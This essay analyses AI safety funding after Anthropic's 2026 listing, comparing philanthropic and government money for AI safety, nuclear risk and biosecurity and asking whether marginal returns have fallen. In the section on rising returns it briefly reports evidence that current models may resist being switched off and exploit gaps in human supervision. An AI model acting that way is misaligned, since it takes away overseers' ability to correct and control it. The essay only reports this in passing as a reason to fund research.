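### What did Anthropic's stock market listing release?

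Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The sale turned several promises of shares into potential donations on a scale that AI safety has never had. The shares reach charity by three routes (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

Anthropic has given 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, to the Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. The shares were worth about $74 billion at the close of trading on 23 November. The board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half over a set baseline. If the baseline is the listing price of $83 a share, as the news site TechCrunch reported, the board could first add shares at $124.50. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for giving the money away or fully explained how it will govern the fund.

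Employees can also pledge shares to charity, and about half of them do. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, though this restriction could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many of the shares may then go into donor-advised funds, where donors set money aside for charity and decide later where to send it. The law does not require these funds to pay out anything in a given year.

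The third route is the personal wealth of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The Associated Press valued the pledged shares at $112 billion at the listing price. But Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They also have to wait longest to sell, until 18 November 2027 at the latest, though they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days.

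TechCrunch valued the donations, excluding the founders', at about $156 billion at $95 a share. The same shares were worth about $144 billion at the 23 November price. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the total by about $1.6 billion, more than the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

Anthropic has reserved no part of these sums for AI safety, and its earlier gifts are a reason not to assume that AI safety will get most of the money. According to Canelakes, Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a programme that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The gift closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. However, at least two of the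 founders have long been interested in effective giving. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* recounts how Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Their interest makes large gifts to AI safety plausible, but it isn't enough to base a forecast on.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much new money might go to AI safety. It starts with Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which might support $37–100 billion a year in giving to all causes. It then narrows this total according to how much donors can sell, how much they will pay out each year and how much of that will go to AI safety. The result depends heavily on the last step. If donors paid out 10% of the $144 billion in Anthropic shares each year,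 1% of that money would give AI safety $144 million a year, and 10% would give it $1.4 billion. The first amount would add modestly to current giving, while the second would nearly double it.

### Governments and companies

Government spending is harder to compare with these grants. The main public bodies are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office. All three belong to larger departments or agencies, and some of their work has little to do with catastrophic risk. The philanthropic totals above do not include their budgets.

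The British institute also oversees grants to outside researchers through the Alignment Project. The project has more than £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK alignment project*. OpenAI said it donated partly because the institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. The first round of grants supported 60 projects in eight countries. The £27 million is separate from the institute's running budget. Schmidt Sciences, one of the backers, also appears in Manifund's table, so adding the two totals could count some grants twice.

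AI companies have given little to outside researchers through their joint fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners in late 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its total funding at just over $10 million. The companies probably spend far more on their own safety teams, but they also decide which work to call safety. Stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, for example, may do nothing to keep a more capable system under control. But if company researchers work on the same problems as the nonprofits, their salaries and compute count as relevant spending, and the field is more crowded than the philanthropic figures suggest.

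### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the usual source for the size of the field. It lists organisations and estimates the number of full-time workers at each, for a total of about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's count for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, so the total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year.

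Part of that rise comes from better counting. The 2025 lists include organisations that the earlier one missed, which raised the author's estimates for past years. The estimate for technical researchers in 2016, for example, went from under 50 to over 100. The new method also exaggerates the early numbers because it assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff. The trends that the author fitted to the new data show slower growth, of 21% a year in technical staff and about 30% a year in non-technical staff. Extrapolating those rates gives a total of about 1,400 by autumn 2026.

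The estimates for individual organisations are rough. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what they called an intuitive guess. For the public bodies, the guesses were 75 people at the UK institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US centre, together about an eighth of the field.

The guesses for technical safety staff at the AI companies were 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These numbers surprised some readers, one of whom thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. The author agreed that the company figures might be too low, because the count covers only teams that work full-time on safety or on understanding the inner workings of models, and leaves out engineers who spend a day a week on safety. The columnist Parmy Olson later wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI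 Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That would allow for a few hundred people, several times the 90 in the 2025 count, though both estimates are small next to the companies' workforces.

Another reader argued that the whole technical count should be 50–100% higher, because each revision had found people who had already been in the field for years and the next would probably do the same. That would raise the technical total to between 900 and 1,200, a range that includes 80,000 Hours' estimate of around 1,000 people in alignment and control. The change of method explains some of the upward revisions, which weakens this argument. But there are other reasons to suspect an undercount, notably that many academics do relevant research without belonging to an AI safety organisation. Some errors inflate the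 count instead. For example, it includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a member of staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

Whatever the true number of people working on AI safety, funding has grown much faster. This affects neglectedness, which here means the percentage that one more dollar or one more person adds to a field. By Manifund's figures, an extra $1 million was 0.18% of a year's philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2025 and 0.05% in 2026, a fall of more than two thirds. One extra worker was 0.09% of the field in 2025 and, if the extrapolation to 1,400 people is right, 0.07% in 2026, a fall of about a fifth. AI safety has therefore become much less neglected for donors, but only somewhat less neglected for people choosing a career.

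### The main figures and their reliability

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount | Year | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million; $351 million; over $1 billion | 2024; 2025; 2026 | High for 2024 and 2025, from the funder itself; the 2026 figure is a projection |
| Manifund | Giving by 13 funders | about $570 million; about $1.85 billion | 2025; 2026 | Fair for 2025; low for 2026, which includes several guesses |
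| Zaremba | OpenAI Foundation grants nearing completion in all four resilience areas | over $130 million | 2026 | High for the total, but with no figure for model safety |
| Taylor | Planned OpenAI Foundation spending, first on all programmes, then on curing diseases and AI resilience only | at least $1 billion; $25 billion | year from March 2026; no end date | Good as a statement of plans; a poor guide to AI safety funding |
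| 凤凰网 | OpenAI Foundation grants for all causes | $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid | 2026 | Fair; second-hand |
| Canelakes | Anthropic's fund, employee pledges and company matching | about $144 billion | November 2026 | Good for the fund's shares, rougher for employee pledges; the value moves with the share price, and the share for AI safety is unknown |
| Canelakes | Pledge by Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | November 2026 | Low as a forecast, since the founders can withdraw it |
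| Particle News | Alignment Project grants, from public and private money | over £27 million | total to date | Fair; second-hand |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies' joint fund for outside research | over $10 million | since late 2023 | High, but a tiny part of company spending |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Full-time workers | 400; about 1,100 | 2022; 2025 | Fair for the order of magnitude; low for single companies |

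## Is AI safety now less neglected than nuclear and biological risk?

Philanthropists now give about 60 times as much to AI safety as to reducing nuclear risk, and perhaps seven times as much as to preventing the worst pandemics. Governments, however, spend billions of dollars a year on nuclear and biological threats and far less on AI safety. AI safety is therefore the least neglected of the three fields if only donations count, but probably the most neglected if all government money counts too. Most of the disagreement is about how much of that government money pays for the same work that a donor's next dollar would.

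### What foundations give to nuclear work

The main public record of nuclear philanthropy is the Peace and Security Funding Index. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, two American nonprofits, compile it from grants by private foundations, public charities and community foundations. They sort the grants into 24 areas, of which nuclear issues are one. All 24 together received 1.2% of the nearly $33 billion in foundation giving that Candid examined, or about $400 million. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, gives these yearly totals for nuclear grants:

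| Year | Nuclear grants ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

Nuclear giving fell by two thirds between 2018 and 2021. The MacArthur Foundation decided in 2021 to leave the field, but that explains little of the fall, because the foundation kept making nuclear grants until 2023. Its grants were also too small to account for a $56 million drop in annual giving. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that they averaged about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020. If the index records all of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded, a few large grants could account for much of the 2018 peak. Toma, who has worked at the Peace and Security Funders Group, estimated total nuclear philanthropy at about $47 million a year, which is a safer baseline than the best or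 worst single year.

### Why MacArthur left

Between 2015 and 2020, the MacArthur Foundation spent $100 million on a programme to end the production of material that can be used in nuclear weapons and to eliminate the stockpiles. It had already given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* describes a 2020 evaluation by the consultancy ORS Impact, which found that grantees had reduced nuclear risk significantly. They had developed credible policies, contributed to small cuts in the production and storage of nuclear material, and helped to keep governments talking. But ORS Impact saw no "line-of-sight" to the programme's goals, which were a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 or a negotiated deal on weapons-usable material by 2030. MacArthur then gave a final $30 million over three years before ending its nuclear funding.

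The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* calls this reasoning puzzling. If one goal was out of reach, MacArthur could have moved the money to other nuclear work with better prospects. The association had a financial interest, since MacArthur provided $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget, but the point is a good one. MacArthur's exit is some evidence that donors can do little to bring about agreements on nuclear material. It is much weaker evidence about crisis hotlines, research on accidental war or the training of new experts. ORS Impact warned against applying its findings to the wider field.

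The loss also fell unevenly. Toma found that MacArthur had supported both the largest nuclear organisations and some groups with few other major funders. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars could decide whether one of the latter groups survives, so the field's total funding is a poor guide to what another dollar would achieve there. Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". But Toma also thought some funders had kept favourite organisations alive for years without giving them enough to do good work, and that some of these groups should merge or close.

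### How large a gap did it leave?

Toma estimated a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023, since MacArthur had given about $15 million a year and Longview Philanthropy expected to start giving about $10 million a year. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* had earlier put the gap at over $7 million, also after allowing for Longview's arrival.

Most of Longview's $10 million never came. Much of it was to come from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in late 2022. Longview was left with about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023. Without the other $9.5 million, Toma's method gives a gap of about $14.5 million and total nuclear philanthropy of about $32 million a year, close to the $30 million that people in the field have since quoted.

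A group of funders has tried to rebuild some of this. In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest private funder of nuclear work, set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The members pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Longview's Carl Robichaud said people might look back on this as the moment the field was revitalised (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). Spread over two years, the full amount comes to $5.1 million a year, about a third of the gap. Some of it may have gone to nuclear work anyway, since several members already funded the field.

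On 29 January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York published two announcements of nuclear risk grants that appear to overlap. *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) announced awards to 20 organisations, all from Carnegie's own money. *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) announced $5.44 million for 12 projects. Only eight of Carnegie's 20 grants, worth about $3 million, came through the consortium, and the consortium's $5.44 million appears to include them. The two announcements therefore come to about $10.7 million together, rather than $13.6 million. Coefficient Giving's single grant to the AI safety organisation Resolution was fifteen times that total.

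Nearly 500 applicants competed for the consortium's 12 awards. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the round funded $5.4 million of more than $68 million in promising proposals. The fund was inviting donations when it gave that figure, and a promising proposal may be much weaker than a winning one. Even so, a donor with another $1 million would have plenty of specific projects to choose from. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined the consortium before its second call for proposals, which closed in May 2026 and offered $50,000 to $1 million per project.

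### Biosecurity funding

Biosecurity has fared much better. Coefficient Giving made $30 million in biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. It had expected to give over $100 million in all of 2026, according to *Request for Proposals*, its call for biosecurity projects that year. It wants to stop people from creating engineered biological threats and to improve the response if they succeed. Its particular worries include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life.

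The OpenAI Foundation has also entered the field. Zaremba gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and monitoring that can detect an outbreak early, because someone using AI could create many different threats. The foundation has given $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without deciding in advance which pathogens to look for. This grant is more than three times the size of the nuclear consortium's first round.

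Some of the new money comes from governments and AI companies. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the British government will put £100 million (about $133 million) into an AI biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and access to their models rather than cash. Credits can reduce researchers' computing costs, but they can't pay for technicians or equipment, so a headline total of £300 million would overstate what the laboratory can spend freely. Teraz.sk's Slovak news report *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026) adds that OpenAI will support research on preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons.

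Much of this growth comes from fear of what AI might do, so the same concern that brought money into AI safety has also brought it into biosecurity. Nuclear funders have tried to make a similar connection. Carnegie's January grants include $400,000 for a programme that teaches AI and nuclear specialists about each other's fields, and Longview funds research on how AI-enabled targeting affects deterrence. So far these sums are tiny by comparison.

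### Do governments already cover nuclear risk?

Everything so far concerns philanthropy, except the British laboratory. Governments spend far more on nuclear matters, and people who compare causes disagree about how much of that spending to count.

Advisers at 80,000 Hours have guessed that the world spends $10 billion a year or more on preventing nuclear war. They reduce this to between $1 billion and $10 billion to adjust for quality. Much of the spending protects one country or gives it an advantage over another, and much non-proliferation work has little to do with a war involving hundreds of warheads.

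People who think donors exaggerate the neglect of nuclear risk start from this range. If it is a 90% confidence interval on a lognormal distribution, the average is about $4 billion a year. Losing all $47 million of philanthropy would then cut total resources by only 1.2%, and losing MacArthur alone would cut them by 0.4%. If returns are logarithmic, such a small change barely raises the value of the next dollar. They add that government programmes lower the risk, because fewer nuclear-armed countries means fewer possible wars, guarded uranium is harder to turn into a bomb, and safer systems cause fewer accidents.

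Critics reply that most of this money is at best loosely connected to preventing nuclear war. Government totals can include reactor safety and some of the upkeep of nuclear arsenals. The largest grant listed under "nuclear issues" in the database behind the Peace and Security Funding Index was a US government agency's payment for storing spent fuel in Maryland. The critics recommend adding up the relevant programmes one by one, and expect a much lower total. The US State Department's arms control bureau, for instance, had a budget of only about $31 million in 2013.

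Programme names can also mislead. In July 2026, the State Department's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund invited proposals for about $750,000 of cooperation with Türkiye on civilian nuclear power, according to fundsforNGOs' *Grants to Support Civilian Nuclear Power Development (US)* (2026). Similarly, the Rockefeller Foundation supports a Global Coalition for Nuclear Philanthropy, which raises money for nuclear energy. Including this coalition in a total for nuclear risk funding would suggest a recovery, even though its money is unrelated to the risk of war.

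### What a nuclear donor's dollar buys

Toma compares the $42 million a year that philanthropists were expected to give after MacArthur's exit with the $63.4 billion that the US government spends on nuclear forces. Someone who believes these weapons deter war could count part of that spending as risk reduction, but buying more weapons does not leave donors with fewer good research projects to fund. It may even make those projects more valuable, if it starts an arms race that has to be managed.

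Longview Philanthropy says it mainly funds policy research that officials can use when a political opportunity arises, training for experts who later work in government, and unofficial talks between rival powers. These are called Track 2 talks when no participant holds an official position, and Track 1.5 talks when some officials join. Governments find it hard to replace such talks, because participants can test ideas that no government is ready to endorse. Toma argues that philanthropy also provides a check on governments, whose security aims can conflict with everyone else's interests.

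But donors and governments do fund overlapping work. The consortium gave $473,500 for an estimate of China's nuclear programme based on public sources, and intelligence agencies surely study that programme too. It also gave the Atlantic Council $680,000 for work on deterrence and escalation, including war games of limited nuclear strikes, and defence ministries run their own war games. The public versions are still useful because outside experts and other governments can check them. But they partly substitute for official work, so some government spending is relevant.

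The size of this share makes a large difference. Suppose that governments spend $4 billion a year, that philanthropy falls from $47 million to $32 million, and that returns are logarithmic. The value of the next philanthropic dollar would then rise as follows:

| Share of the $4 billion that does the same work as philanthropy | Rise in the value of the next dollar |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47% |
| 1% | 21% |
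| 10% | 3% |
| 100% | 0.4% |

Those who would count all government money object to counting only a share of it. They argue that people use neglectedness as a shortcut when they don't know how cost-effective the work in a field is, so discounting government spending because it seems ineffective assumes part of the answer. This is a sound objection to 80,000 Hours' adjustment for quality, but it has less force against an adjustment for overlap. A programme to guard plutonium could be an excellent use of money and still leave every opportunity for unofficial talks untouched. It would count for little in the donor's calculation because it does different work.

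The objectors also suggest evaluating specific projects instead of adding up spending. This would settle the question where it can be done, but estimates of how much a dialogue or policy paper lowers the chance of nuclear war are very rough.

### The same test for AI safety

AI companies raise a similar problem. They train models to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and behave predictably, partly because customers would not buy them otherwise. The profit motive is no reason to leave this work out, as long as the work also helps to control more capable systems. If a company finds a reliable way to stop its models from deceiving users, donors no longer need to fund the same discovery, whatever the company's motive.

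Companies have a harder time supplying independent evaluation, because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's judgement of its own product. Zaremba accepts that AI companies invest substantially in model safety but argues that the field also needs independent institutions to test models and public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely. SecureBio, which evaluates the biological risks of AI models, said that the OpenAI Foundation's grant would not influence what it says about OpenAI's models or anyone else's. The case for funding independent evaluation resembles the case for nuclear philanthropy, where donors pay for criticism and advice that governments can't credibly provide about themselves.

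Nobody publishes a reliable total for company safety work. The 2025 count of the field found 90 technical safety staff at four large AI companies and 135 people at the British, American and European public bodies. If each cost $1 million a year, including computing, they would add $225 million to the philanthropic total. If the companies had 300 such staff instead of 90, the addition would be $435 million. Computing could make the true cost much higher. On these assumptions, AI safety has roughly $1.9–2.3 billion in relevant resources in 2026, most of it from philanthropists.

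Biosecurity lies between the other two. Philanthropists give it about $1 billion a year, most of which comes from large health funders, such as the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, and pays for vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how pathogens cause illness. These funders focus mainly on natural outbreaks, but a system that detects an ordinary flu strain early may also detect an engineered virus, and a faster way to make vaccines would help against either. General health work therefore probably overlaps more with preventing the worst pandemics than a nuclear arsenal does with a peace dialogue.

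### Three ways to count

The table below compares the fields under three rules. For biosecurity, the first row counts only donors who focus on catastrophic risks. It extends Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to a full year (about $225 million) and adds a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million for AI resilience, assuming an equal four-way split. The second row assumes, only for illustration, that between 1% and 10% of the other money spent on nuclear and biological risks does the same work as philanthropy. The third row counts at full value everything intended to reduce the danger, but leaves out nuclear weapons and the development of AI itself.

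| Rule | Nuclear risk | Biosecurity | AI safety | Most neglected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | about $30 million | about $250 million | about $1.6–1.9 billion | nuclear, biosecurity, AI |
| Philanthropy plus relevant government and company spending | $70–430 million | $350 million–1.2 billion | $1.9–2.3 billion | nuclear, biosecurity, AI, though the first two could swap |
| All spending on risk reduction | $10 billion or more | up to $10 billion | $2 billion or more | probably AI, biosecurity, nuclear |

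The order reverses between the first row and the last. The second row is the right one for a donor, but its result depends heavily on the 1–10% range. If governments spend $4 billion on nuclear work, about half of that would have to substitute for philanthropy for the field to have as much relevant money as AI safety. If they spend the full $10 billion, a fifth would be enough. In biosecurity the share would have to be at least 18%, because total spending on the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. An 18% overlap in biosecurity is more plausible than a 50% overlap in nuclear work, so the case for being more neglected than AI safety is weaker for biosecurity than for nuclear work.

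The last row is the least certain for AI. Anyone who counts reactor safety as nuclear risk reduction should also count the money that AI companies spend on reliability, security and preventing misuse. That could add billions of dollars and change the order again. Many comparisons mistakenly count spending broadly in one field and narrowly in another, for example by comparing the whole $10 billion for nuclear risk with the budgets of AI safety nonprofits.

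### Has biosecurity grown as fast as AI safety?

The largest funder of both AI safety and biosecurity has given biosecurity an inflow of money comparable to the one into AI safety. The argument from neglectedness assumes that the other fields have had no such inflow.

| Year | AI safety commitments ($ million) | Biosecurity grants ($ million) | AI safety ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 30 | 5.6 |
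| 2025 | 351 | 65 | 5.4 |
| 2026 | over 1,000, projected for the full year | over 150 by September, or about 225 at the same rate | about 4.4 |

Coefficient Giving slightly more than doubled its giving to each field in 2025. Its 2026 figures are not directly comparable, because the $1 billion for AI safety is a projection and the $150 million for biosecurity is only what it has given so far. If biosecurity grants continue at the same pace for the rest of the year, they will reach 7.5 times their 2024 level, compared with about six times for AI safety. If returns are logarithmic in both fields, growth at these rates would leave the relative value of extra funding about where it was in 2024, or shift it slightly in favour of AI safety. Coefficient Giving may also have expanded both programmes because it sees good opportunities in both, and it says it has more promising projects than people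 to carry them out.

Whether biosecurity funding has grown as fast as AI safety funding depends on which donors are counted. By Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient Giving will raise their AI safety giving from about $160 million in 2025 to about $850 million in 2026. Biosecurity has the OpenAI Foundation's new programme but no comparable group of new funders. If the older health foundations are included, an extra $195 million from Coefficient Giving since 2024 would raise a total of $1 billion by only about 20%. So biosecurity funding has grown about as fast as AI safety funding among funders focused on catastrophic risks, but much more slowly on the broader definition. On that definition, biosecurity also had far more money to begin with.

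Nuclear risk is the clearer case of neglect. Its philanthropic funding is about a third below the 2014–2020 average, and the consortium has so far replaced only part of what MacArthur gave. Meanwhile, the danger has grown. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. That makes nuclear work more important but may make some of it less tractable. Axios noted in 2025 that arms control was not a high priority for either Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping, and MacArthur had left partly because it judged that political conditions did not favour its goals.

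An extra $1 million adds about 3% to a year of nuclear philanthropy, 0.4% to biosecurity giving focused on catastrophes and 0.05% to AI safety giving. If only philanthropy counts and returns are logarithmic, the combined importance and tractability of AI safety would have to be about 60 times that of nuclear work for the extra $1 million to do as much good there. The figure for 2025 was about 19 times, based on Manifund's total of roughly $570 million for AI safety that year. If a tenth of the $4 billion in government spending also counts, nuclear work has about $430 million and AI safety about $2 billion, and the required advantage falls from 60 times to roughly five.

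## Have returns in AI safety actually fallen?

The largest funder of AI safety more than tripled its technical grants between 2024 and 2025, and its staff think each dollar did about as much good as before. Their assessment is the most direct evidence on marginal returns in the field. But they were judging their own grants, and because their team grew as fast as its budget, the assessment doesn't show what more money would have done without more staff. Studies of other research fields suggest that funding increases this rapid often achieve less than funders hope.

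### What the grantmakers report

Jake Mendel joined Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team in late 2024. His *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) reports that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. The team thinks the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same, meaning that it gave about three times as much both to its very best projects and to borderline ones.

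A funder working down a fixed list of projects would instead have funded the best ones in the first year and spent the extra $100 million on weaker ones. If the team's own budget is treated as the whole field, growth from $40 million to $140 million lowers the marginal return by 71% on a logarithmic curve and by 47% on a square-root curve, and even the smaller fall should have been noticeable.

Mendel does not explain how the team compared the two years. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes grantmakers in the field as usually relying on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They use calculations mostly for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. Many of the 2025 grants were also only months old when Mendel wrote, so the team was largely comparing its hopes for new projects with its hopes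 for earlier ones. Mendel was recruiting grantmakers at the time and so had a reason to present the work favorably.

If a funder never lowers its standard, its weakest grants will look equally good every year, whatever happens to returns. Diminishing returns would instead make it harder to find enough grants that meet the standard. The most informative part of Mendel's report is therefore that the team found $100 million more in such grants within a year.

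A commenter on Mendel's post questioned the standard, arguing that most of the funder's grantmakers lack technical models of the hard parts of alignment and so mostly pass over the work that people with such models favour. If so, impact per dollar could have stayed constant at a disappointing level.

The claim also covers only part of Coefficient Giving's work on AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives slightly higher totals for technical safety than Mendel does. The organisation's later, larger totals include security and fieldbuilding.

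| Source | What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel | Grants by the technical safety team | $40 million | over $140 million | over 3.5 times |
| Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Technical safety, over 200 grants in 2025 | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
| Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times |

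Technical safety made up less than half of the larger total in 2025. Mendel's judgement does not cover the rest, or grants for AI policy.

### Too few people to give the money away

In March 2026, a former grantmaker who spent about 20 minutes on the question roughly estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. If that is right and the number has not changed much, each of them was responsible, on average, for $10–19 million of the field's philanthropic giving in 2025 and will be responsible for $31–62 million in 2026.

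Much of their work is creating projects rather than choosing among applications. Mendel recalls that the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for the computing in one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something much larger. They then founded Theorem, which develops tools for proving mathematically that software does what it should. Both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations among its fellow start-ups, though that measures its commercial promise rather than any reduction in risk.

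Such conversations don't happen because there are too few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has rejected or delayed some promising proposals because nobody had time to assess them. It also closed an open call for AI governance projects so that staff could spend more time finding founders for new ones. 80,000 Hours has heard from other major funders that staff time limits their giving too, although 80,000 Hours gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. Hiring is slow because the best candidates usually want to stay in research. When Mendel got an offer, the team had no other candidates left.

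Returns can hold steady for two different reasons. The returns curve may not have flattened yet, in which case another $10 million achieves about as much as the last $10 million, even with no new staff. Or the field may have been short of something besides money, such as grantmakers, and since obtained more of it. While such a shortage lasts, more money alone achieves little, but one more grantmaker can achieve a great deal.

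Coefficient Giving's experience fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Suppose each grantmaker covers a separate area of research and returns are logarithmic within each area. Going from one grantmaker with $40 million to three with $140 million raises spending per area to only about $47 million, so the marginal return falls by 14%. A team relying on gut feeling might well describe that as "about the same". If the original grantmaker had spent all $140 million in one area, the marginal return would have fallen by 71%. The team's report is therefore compatible with returns to money falling quickly when the number of grantmakers stays fixed.

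A colleague of Mendel's made a similar point in a comment on the post. The colleague thought that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. There were probably other areas of similar size that nobody on the team had time to explore. Each would contain some outstanding projects as well as mediocre ones, which would explain how the best grants could triple along with the rest.

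The shortage has puzzled people who know the field well. One writer, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could immediately name five organisations that might each use another $10 million well. The writer asked why Coefficient Giving needs specialists if a newcomer can find good grants in a month or two. A manager there replied that some organisations want to limit their dependence on one donor, some are waiting for a decision, and some could do useful things with the money, but not useful enough to meet the funder's standard. The last reason is ordinary diminishing returns. The known organisations can use more money, but at least some of it would do less good than Coefficient Giving's present grants.

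The impact of an extra grantmaker is also easy to overstate. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expects a new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He says that without the recruit, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If a dollar spent next year does 80% as much good as a dollar spent now, moving $30 million a year earlier is worth an extra $6 million in grants now, not $30 million. The gain is larger if the best opportunities disappear in the meantime. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers leaving a major AI laboratory who had other job offers and would probably not have started their organisation if the grant had come later.

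The shortage of staff time has also limited giving less than expected. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might concentrate on helping to start organisations that could grow later. But it sped up its decisions, and by September it was on course to commit almost three times as much as in 2025. Most of the grants over $20 million that it had ever made for global catastrophic risks were from 2026. Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. However, diminishing returns should appear first in larger grants to established organisations, which have usually funded their best ideas already. Mendel's favourable judgement predates this increase in giving.

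### Has the whole curve moved?

The comparison with gold mining in the first section implies that the earliest money in a field does the most good, but Coefficient Giving came to think that returns in technical AI safety were rising. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, admits in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that it was slow to act on this because it had struggled to hire a senior specialist and was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants.

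*The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives a similar account from someone less senior in the organisation. Its author began in 2021 by splitting the week between technical grants and capacity building (bringing people into the field and training them). They came to believe the capacity-building team had several times more impact, perhaps ten times, and joined it full-time. They still think people underrate capacity building, but now consider the opportunities in technical safety significantly better than in 2021.

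Advances in AI can raise the returns curve in at least three ways, and they affect the next dollar differently.

If dangerous AI systems are closer and more likely, each reduction in risk is worth more, so the marginal return on any work that can still influence the outcome rises in proportion.

New experiments have become possible. Researchers once had to argue in theory about whether an AI system would resist being switched off or exploit gaps in human supervision. Berger reports that current models provide suggestive evidence of both, so researchers can test specific predictions and improve their countermeasures. According to Coefficient Giving, technical work used to lack useful research paradigms, but by early 2025 it mainly lacked money and talent. Such a change adds projects that rank among the best available.

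Research may also become cheaper, for example because AI can write code or help to verify it. If returns are logarithmic, this does not change how much good the next dollar does. When each dollar buys twice as much research, the field also has twice as much research already, so each additional unit is worth half as much and the two effects cancel. In general, making research c times cheaper multiplies the marginal return per dollar by c^(1−η). With square-root returns (η = 0.5), halving the cost raises the marginal return by 41%.

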